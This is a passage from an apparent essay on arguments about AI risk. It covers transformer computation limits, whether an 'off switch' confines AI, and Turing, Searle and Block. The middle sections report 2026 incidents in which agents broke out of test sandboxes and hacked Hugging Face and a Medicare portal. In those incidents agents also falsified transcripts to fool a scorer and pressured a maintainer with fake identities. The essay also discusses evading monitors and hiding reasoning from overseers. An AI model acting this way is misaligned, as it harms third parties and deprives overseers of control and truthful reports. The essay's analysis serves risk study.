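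They also discuss a second form of Justaism, "it's just a machine". In its strongest version, cognition is human by definition, so a machine can't have any. They accept that this is logically valid but object that it is unproductive, since biologists learned a lot by extending words such as "emotion" to animals. It is weaker still as an argument about risk, because a program that empties a bank account causes the same loss even if theft by definition requires a human thief.

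### Explaining a behaviour away

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses the term "architectural redundancy argument" for the claim that, given a complete account of a model's algorithm, we don't need beliefs or goals to explain its behaviour. The reply from Marr's levels applies here, because if accounts at different levels competed, a complete account of neurons would make human beliefs redundant too.

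*Deflating Deflationism* treats this as one case of a broader "etiological strategy", which appeals to the causes of a behaviour. With its conditions written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. A model's training or mechanism explains some behaviour.
2. This explanation competes with one that credits the model with a mental capacity, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.
3. It is also the better explanation.
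4. So the behaviour is not evidence of the capacity.

The second premise is hard to defend in the case of reasoning. A model may have learned to reason because that helped it to predict text, in which case both explanations are true. The third premise usually rests on the simplicity of the next-word explanation, but "it predicts the next token" fits every output equally well after the fact, so it gives little idea of what the model will do next.

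The training task, predicting the next word, is a useful guide to where models go wrong, though not to whether they are dangerous. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son"; the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even to versions in which the mother died. Someone who knew that they had learned from text full of the original riddle might well have predicted the mistake.

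The strategy works best against what models say about themselves. Human writing is full of people describing their feelings, so a model trained on it will produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* considers this a stronger argument than architectural redundancy, because it concerns how the behaviour came about. It mentions a Claude model that ran a vending business in Anthropic's offices and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". By the same reasoning, a chatbot that writes "I want to escape" gives rather weak evidence that it will try, since science fiction contains plenty of such lines. The reasoning does not apply to a chatbot that produces a working program for breaking into a server, because the program works even if the chatbot learned every line from human examples.

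Another version of the strategy tries to exclude the capacity altogether:

1. A behaviour is evidence of a capacity only in a system with the right history or the right kind of body.
2. Language models lack that history or body.
3. So the behaviour is not evidence of the capacity in a language model.

Bender and her co-authors argued that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". *Deflating Deflationism* answers that a model might learn to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train it on human preferences, and that cognitive science isn't advanced enough to say which histories are necessary for which abilities. Even if Bender is right, a fraudulent email with no intent behind it can still persuade an accountant to send money. To draw a conclusion about safety from her argument,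 someone would have to show that the harm depends on intent.

### Failures that count against a capacity

The other approach that *Deflating Deflationism* examines is the "robustness strategy", which looks at mistakes:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

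If a pupil does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, he may have memorised her questions. Researchers can check whether a model has done the same by writing new questions, although it isn't obvious how different they have to be from the old ones. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not be enough.

The conclusion is modest and often correct, but it fails when something other than a missing capacity explains the mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah, and nobody infers from this that they can't reason. It can also be hard to say what the capacity includes. Human beliefs tend to come with discomfort at contrary evidence, but it's debatable whether a system without that discomfort would lack beliefs.

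An AI system doesn't always need to be reliable to cause harm. Suppose an agent can break into one company network in ten and fails foolishly at the rest. If the attempts are independent, someone who points it at thirty networks has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ chance of getting into at least one, or about 96%. But a plan with a hundred steps, each with a 95% chance of success, works only 0.6% of the time if the agent can't recover from errors. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to worry less about long plans in which mistakes can't be corrected, but not about attacks that anybody can easily repeat.

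### Denials that no evidence could change

Gilestro, a neurobiologist, accuses some sceptics of holding a position that no result could refute. In what he calls the mimicry trap, a person decides beforehand that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, sees it do something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, and reclassifies the performance as imitation. His main example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs it, Floridi's argument is that intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models process only the formal structure of text, so they lack intelligence however well they perform. No performance can change this conclusion for someone who accepts both premises, because any success is then more processing of formal structure.

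As a test, Gilestro asks sceptics to say what a system would have to do to change their minds. They must commit to the criterion in advance, and it must be measurable and also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge against Floridi if Floridi or a defender supplied such a criterion. He also accepts that doubts about particular matters, such as whether a model's words connect to the world, can be legitimate.

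The charge is fair against a purely definitional denial, but such a denial was never very reassuring. If it is compatible with anything an AI system might do, it is compatible with a successful attack on a power station. Floridi even grants that these systems have agency. Schmidt told Soares that the way to stop a model from deceiving its user is to tell it to do all the steps, "and then it'll follow them". Soares answered, "Sometimes." The charge does not apply to Schmidt's claim, because an experiment could settle their disagreement.

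Optimistic claims about AI's abilities can be just as hard to test. Aaronson proposes that it is "only a matter of years" before AI of the current type matches the best humans at any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from. He calls this claim falsifiable, though he admits it contains some weasel phrases. Because he doesn't give a number of years, it isn't clear when anyone could declare it false.

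### What a proof of incapacity requires

A sound argument from design has to do three things:

1. Name a resource, such as memory, time or a type of input.
2. Prove that the task requires it.
3. Show that the system people actually use doesn't have it.

Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* attributes the mistake to how models receive text. A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so it has no direct access to the letters. Many people took the mistake as proof that the models were stupid, but a person would have a similar difficulty if asked how many brushstrokes there are in a Chinese character she had only heard spoken. She couldn't look at the character to count them, though she might know the number if she had learned it separately.

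The limit is real but very easy to remove. If the user types the word with spaces between the letters, each letter is likely to arrive as its own token. If a harness lets the model run programs, the model can count the letters with one line of code. Neither change alters the model's weights. The original failure was evidence only about tasks that depend on spelling, so it had little bearing on whether the same model could, for example, find a flaw in a company's software.

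### What a transformer can do in one pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves limits on what transformers can compute when they read an input and answer at once, without writing anything in between. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at the same time, so only a fixed number of operations can happen one after another, however long the input is.

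To make this precise, they compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and checks the total against a fixed number. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only when there are at most three 1s outputs 0 for 110011, which has four. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

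The proof assumes that every number inside the transformer has at most about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can then do the arithmetic of one layer. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so joining their circuits gives a circuit that also has fixed depth. Such a transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass.

The next step is to find a problem outside TC⁰. Imagine five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and a long list of instructions for swapping them. The problem is to decide whether the instructions return every cup to its starting place. This is a version of the word problem for S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. It is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed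 depth, could solve the cup problem, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

Most experts believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved it, so the result is only that either TC⁰ = NC¹ or no one-pass transformer of this kind can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. The paper's other impossibility results rest on similar conjectures. The one for solving systems of linear equations assumes that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

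Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limit concerns exact solutions to sufficiently large problems, and that a transformer may handle small ones without difficulty. In the cups example, one can group the swaps in pairs, replace each pair with the single rearrangement it amounts to, then pair up the results, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps, so a model with dozens of layers might cope with very long lists if it learned this method in training. The theorem guarantees that the model would eventually fail as the lists grew, but it doesn't give the length at which that would happen.

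The limit also depends on which idealised transformer the mathematicians chose. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) summarises earlier proofs for "hard" attention, where a model can attend only to the best-matching positions. Those transformers fall into a weaker class, AC⁰, and can't tell whether most of the bits in a long input are 1s, which a single threshold gate can do. Modelling attention more realistically removed this apparent incapacity without any change to an actual AI.

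### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they worked out how much difference this makes.

In the cups example, the starting order is ABCDE. The first instruction swaps the first and second cups, so the model writes BACDE. The next swaps the second and fifth, so it writes BECDA. Each line depends only on the line before and one new instruction, so a single pass can easily produce it. The text serves as the memory that the layers lack. With 1,000 instructions the model needs 1,000 steps, and since there are only 120 arrangements, one symbol per step is enough to record the current one.

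The general result relates the number of written steps, t(n), to the running time of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and the right side contains those that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before it answers. The symbol between them means that everything on the left is also on the right. The proof constructs a transformer that imitates the machine, writing one token for each step. The paper also proves upper bounds, and the combined results are as follows.

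| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Many written steps greatly extend what a transformer can compute, but a few hardly help, and Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name a reasoning problem for which log n steps would make the difference. Their construction assumes slight changes to how attention and the rescaling of numbers between layers work in the standard design. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different formal model. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026)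 reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that written steps take them beyond it.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but don't establish whether training finds that setting. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) addresses that question for a simple task. The input describes two separate chains of points, and the model must name the last point of the chain that contains a given point. A transformer of fixed depth can't do this in general without writing out intermediate steps, unless TC⁰ = NC¹. According to the paper's full title, rewarding correct outcomes leads transformers to reason "only with the right data".

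### Where the limits stop

The problems that Merrill and Sabharwal excluded for one-pass transformers include "AI planning". The excluded task is to solve every planning problem of a certain formal type, of any size, without a mistake and without writing anything down. No human planner could do that, and carrying out a dangerous plan doesn't require it, so the result doesn't prove that language models can't plan or can't carry out a dangerous plan. Current models also don't have to work without writing anything down. Developers now train them to write out intermediate steps, and agents read the results of their own actions before they choose the next one.

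Some limits hold for any feasible amount of computation. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need around eleven million years to try them all. Unless there is a faster method than guessing, no AI will break such a key by computation. This is a sound argument from design about a real danger, but it doesn't rule out getting the key another way, such as by tricking an employee who has it.

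The limit on single passes might help with safety in another way. If a harmful plan takes more consecutive steps of reasoning than the layers allow, the model has to write some of it down, where an overseer can read it. The proofs don't guarantee that the overseer could understand it. In the cup problem, for example, a model could use 120 arbitrary words for the 120 arrangements and still get the right answer.

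A proven limit applies only to the setup it was proved for. A proof about a transformer that answers immediately doesn't carry over to the same transformer with ten thousand tokens of working, and a proof about the model with its working doesn't carry over to an agent that can run code. If the usual conjecture is right, a transformer can't solve a large system of linear equations in a single pass, but an agent with a Python interpreter can do it with one short command.

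## The argument that an AI is confined to a server room

An AI system stops running when someone cuts the power, so some people conclude that we needn't fear a machine that sits in a server room and depends on us for everything. Unlike the remark that an AI is only numbers, this argument bears directly on risk, because it concerns a system's access to the world. A system that people could always stop in time would be fairly safe, however capable it was.

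*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science opinion piece from September 2026, argues that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains. It says that if people interrupt the power or disconnect the network, the machine stops "in most scenarios". Two months later, SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that "you can just unplug the AI we have now". Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own electricity, spare parts and guarded warehouse, but says we are nowhere close to that.

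Neither writer claims that AI is harmless. Live Science expects that AI-enabled cyberattacks could do extraordinary financial damage, and Gyges worries about surveillance. What they reject is the rogue AI that nobody can stop. Written out in full, their argument needs four premises:

1. An AI system runs on hardware that people supply and maintain.
2. It can act on the world only through channels that people provide.
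3. If it starts to do serious harm, people will notice in time.
4. They will then be able and willing to cut it off.
5. So an AI system cannot do serious harm that people want to prevent.

The first two premises are mostly true, but they don't protect anyone by themselves. A runaway lorry stops when it runs out of fuel, but it can hit many people first. The conclusion depends on the third and fourth premises, which are about what people do, and several incidents in 2026 tested them.

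### What dependence on hardware rules out

The need for hardware does limit an AI. The largest models run on scarce chips in big data centres, so they can't spread from laptop to laptop as a computer virus does. They also need electricity, so an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop working.

A Live Science article suggests that a truly intelligent system would know that destroying its own support would be self-defeating. That knowledge might restrain a system that thinks far ahead and aims to keep running. It wouldn't restrain a system that does damage without understanding that it depends on that support, just as some viruses kill the host whose cells they need to reproduce. The article's main concern is systems of this kind, "incomplete intelligences" with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure.

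The first premise would fail if a model could copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control. To do this, an agent would have to obtain the weights, move a very large file without being detected, find and pay for suitable machines, and keep them running. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run trials of self-replication. Before the incidents of 2026, success rates in these trials had risen from under 5% to over 60%, but the institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

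An AI can score high on a test of escape and still pose a low real risk. An escape takes several steps, each of which adds to the chance of failure, and a real hosting company may ask for identification that a test leaves out. But an agent that can keep trying unnoticed needs to succeed only once, so this reassurance also depends on the third premise.

### Channels that nobody meant to provide

The best-known incident of 2026 began in a test that should have had no internet access. In July, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that drove most of the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents needed to install software packages, which came from an internal service with a limited internet connection. Agents found ways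 to reach the internet through that service and to leave messages for one another on it. From there they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve because of mistakes in the exercises. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they expected it to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

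It is unclear whether people "provided" this channel. Somebody had connected the package service to the internet, but nobody meant the agents to get online through it. The second premise is true only if it counts every existing connection as provided, including those nobody intended. But it would be much comfort only if it were limited to intended connections, because security staff don't guard connections they don't know about.

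Even when people give an AI internet access deliberately, it can use that access in ways they didn't intend. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

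Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

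The Australian case involved a much more ordinary task. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around the site's blocks and "didn't accept ‘no’ for an answer". It reached non-public files as well as public ones, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Any agent that can look things up online has the kind of access this one started with.

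Gyges points out that essential equipment, such as a power substation, generally isn't on the internet, and that an intruder would have to get past a fence and an armed guard. This is a sound argument based on how the equipment is set up. The lack of a connection protects the substation from an AI that is online. Keeping an AI on an isolated computer would also protect people from it, except from anything it could get its users to do.

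### People as a channel

Live Science itself says that an advanced AI would most likely exert control through influence, including misleading people and manipulating institutions. An AI needs only a text window to do this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how well such influence works in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

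In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points more each group of human persuaders shifted ratings, compared with the control group, and how many points further AI shifted them. The last row comes from the second experiment.

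| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers, chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

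The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting an engineer to break a security rule. The people in these experiments had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by agreeing. In the case AISI reported, an agent tried to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. But AISI also says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that human vigilance prevented it, with no technical barrier as a backup.

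The result about speed suggests a simple precaution for people guarding an off switch, who could accept only short messages sent at a human pace. The AI will then be about as persuasive as a champion debater, which is still persuasive enough to justify having more than one guard.

### Noticing in time

The damage that an agent does before people stop it depends on how fast it works and on two delays:

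D = r × (t₁ + t₂)

Here r is the damage per hour, t₁ is the time until someone notices and t₂ is the time from noticing to stopping. An off switch shortens only t₂. In AISI's case t₂ was short, since staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so t₁ was about three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself as it ran.

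| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents found out |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| AISI's exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The FBI had already been alerted by the time OpenAI noticed the attack, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

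Activity in the attack fell after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but nobody at OpenAI ended the attack by pulling a plug. Other agents carried on, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked a route that the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again. OpenAI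 had therefore cut a connection before the attack, but it did not yet understand the problem.

The Medicare case took far longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statements and press reports, says that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, in an email to a public inbox. The agency that runs the portal first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The portal's defences had not detected the intrusion. Later in the year, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra as well.

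Anthropic also found its cases after the fact. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). A person who checked a few hundred runs at random would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In one of the three cases, the newest model concluded by itself that its target was real and stopped. This is encouraging, because t₁ is irrelevant when a model stops by itself. But Anthropic notes that even this model went further than the company would have liked, and an older one, Opus 4.7, recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking.

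People monitoring an agent also need records that the agent can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. They were trying to fool the scorer, but a person relying on the same transcripts would have been misled too. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

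Gyges accepts that companies weren't paying attention but thinks they have learned their lesson, and that there have been no big incidents since the one in July because people now monitor their AI. That may be right, and OpenAI says it has put much more computing power into monitoring what its agents write as they reason. But OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare intrusion for about two months, so a similar one in October might easily still have been unknown when Gyges wrote on 27 November. The months without a known incident since July are evidence of improvement, but the most recent months are the weakest evidence.

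Faster detection might still be too slow for some harms. After AISI's disclosure, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). If an agent can empty an account or publish a stolen file in a second, t₁ would have to be less than a second.

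### Being able and willing to switch it off

Once people understood what was happening, they stopped the agents. AISI ended its runs and cut internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the weights of the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs. Axios reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra, its next model. None of the systems resisted well enough to prevent people from turning them off, which is a point in favour of Live Science and Gyges.

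These shutdowns caused fairly little disruption, though. The models were in tests or not yet on sale, and OpenAI says the events didn't affect the availability of its products. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and many businesses build their own services on the same models. Turning off one of those models would interrupt those conversations and services, possibly because of a false alarm.

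The trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose that a shutdown costs C, that it would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real, and that the probability of this is p. Shutting down is worth it on average when p × L > C, that is, when

p > C / L

If a shutdown costs £50 million and the possible loss is £1 billion, anyone who thinks the danger is more than 5% likely should shut the system down. But most of the loss may fall on other people. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of it would compare £50 million with £100 million and wait until the danger was more than 50% likely. Legal liability lowers that threshold by making the company bear more of the loss. Early evidence of a new kind of problem seldom convinces anyone that the danger is 50% likely, and on 27 June it didn't convince OpenAI's staff to stop an internal test.

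Gyges offers some contrary evidence. Many of the outages in autumn 2026 seem to have happened because a bank or another firm found a security problem and took its own site down to fix it. So organisations will accept a day-long shutdown that they can plan. We can't infer from this what they would do about an open-ended one while a rival's model is still running.

Switching off an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what its agents had left there. Axios reports that at OpenAI, a model in a separate run found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights. The key would still have worked if the agents that obtained it had all been switched off.

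Some models also have no single off switch. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. The hardware requirement still limits who can run them. A government could in principle cut off a data centre, but it would have to know which one was running the model.

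### Whether the fault lies with the human handlers

The *Los Angeles Times* column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (late September 2026) argues that these systems remained under the control of their handlers, who encouraged the behaviour and failed to pay attention. It quotes Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who wrote of the OpenAI incident that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

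This seems largely right as a judgement about blame, since OpenAI chose the tests, reduced the safeguards and missed the warnings. But it weakens the server-room argument, which relies on the handlers doing their job. The column says that humans can control AI systems "if they bother to do so", which turns the third premise into a condition that people may not meet.

The handlers made mistakes in training as well as in supervision. OpenAI found that during training, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. The people who ran the training didn't intend to teach this. A company that fixed only its monitoring would still have to contain the same tendency next time.

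Gyges also argues that the AIs that hacked into important things had been told to hack and picked the wrong target, "a reasonable mistake". That fits some of Anthropic's cases quite well. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so it was natural to treat any system it could reach as part of the exercise. The explanation fits the Hugging Face attack less well, since METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. It doesn't fit the Medicare case at all, because that agent's job was to research medical spending.

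The column also cites Michael Vermeer, a specialist in technology and security at the research organisation RAND. He and his colleagues examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They said that such threats "cannot be ruled out", but found that each would require human action and that anyone who attempted it would face significant constraints. This is a much better reason for calm about extinction than the off switch, because it concerns what such a catastrophe would require. It is less reassuring about smaller disasters, and the need for human action protects us only as long as an AI can't deceive or persuade people into taking that action.

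If the problem is careless handlers, the obvious remedy is the one Gyges recommends, making people watch what their AI is doing, as we do with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Inspectors in those industries check that somebody is watching, and a firm that stops can lose its licence. Gyges says AI companies are mostly keeping watch now "even without the law making them".

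## The view that only behaviour matters

People who monitor an AI see what it does but very little of how it does it. Some people think that only behaviour matters. In their view, if a system can plan, persuade and break into computers, what it is made of makes no difference. This is a natural reply to the remark that an AI is only numbers, but it can mean at least three things.

- The claim about minds: thinking is nothing more than behaving suitably, so whatever behaves like a thinker is one.
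- The claim about harm: two systems with the same input-output function and the same access are equally dangerous.
- The claim about evidence: to find out how dangerous a system is, we need only look at how it has behaved so far.

People treat the claims about minds, harm and evidence as if one implied another. Someone who argues that a chatbot doesn't really think may conclude that it is harmless. Someone who argues that only a system's outputs can hurt anyone may conclude that a model with a clean test record is safe. Neither conclusion follows. The claim about minds is probably false, but the claim about harm does not depend on it and is very nearly true. The claim about evidence is false even for a network that only adds two numbers.

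### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing pointed out that nobody observes other people's thoughts either. We go by what they say and do, and politely assume that everyone thinks.

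MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), an online philosophy course, presents the Turing test as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. Behaviourists hold that words like "clever" describe how people act or would act, rather than what goes on inside them. Turing was a little more cautious, since he allowed that a machine might think and still fail the test.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objects that the Turing test makes intelligence depend on how gullible the judge is. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it answered with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

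Block therefore improved the definition before he attacked it. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. This definition needs no judge. Because it refers to a capacity, it also includes people whom a simpler definition would wrongly exclude, such as a clever person who pretends to be stupid or a paralysed person who can't reply.

### Searle's room

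The best-known argument against the claim about minds comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in pieces of paper with Chinese writing on them, and the rules tell him which Chinese characters to pass out in return. He knows no Chinese, but the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. The argument goes like this:

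1. The man in the room carries out the program, and his replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program would have nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
4. So neither running the program nor giving such replies is enough for understanding.

Many critics answer that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can answer that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one can't tell what the other understands.

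Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols.

The Chinese room argument relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and that intuition depends on what we picture. Computing a single token of a large model's output by hand would take thousands of years, and our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not be much use for a process like that.

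### Block's list of conversations

Block's example avoids this difficulty because his machine does almost nothing. In the example, a team of programmers writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

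The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A critic gains little by attributing intelligence to the whole system, since that system is a list and a search through it.

Block argues that he isn't changing the meaning of "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows a performance to mislead us. His example is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds out how the man does it will stop thinking he is a genius. Block would still count Martians with a psychology very different from ours as intelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up recorded replies.

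The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Take a single message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible texts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could only cover messages of up to about 17 words. Most of the possible texts are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block's own rough estimate of the number of meaningful strings in an hour-long test is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

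He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim about minds is about what thinking is, so one conceivable thing that behaves suitably without thinking would refute it. A defender could borrow from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avoid such explosions, and define intelligence as sensible behaviour that doesn't rely on an impossibly large search. But this is a condition on how the machine works, so anyone who adds it has given up the idea that only behaviour matters.

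Block's argument is much stronger as an objection to defining intelligence by behaviour than as a guide to real machines. A real system that gives sensible replies to a wide range of new 100-word messages can't have looked up every reply, so its success is some evidence that it works them out. It may still rely partly on stored answers. Block suggests that a machine combining a fairly small number of recorded conversations with Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

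### The same instructions from a table

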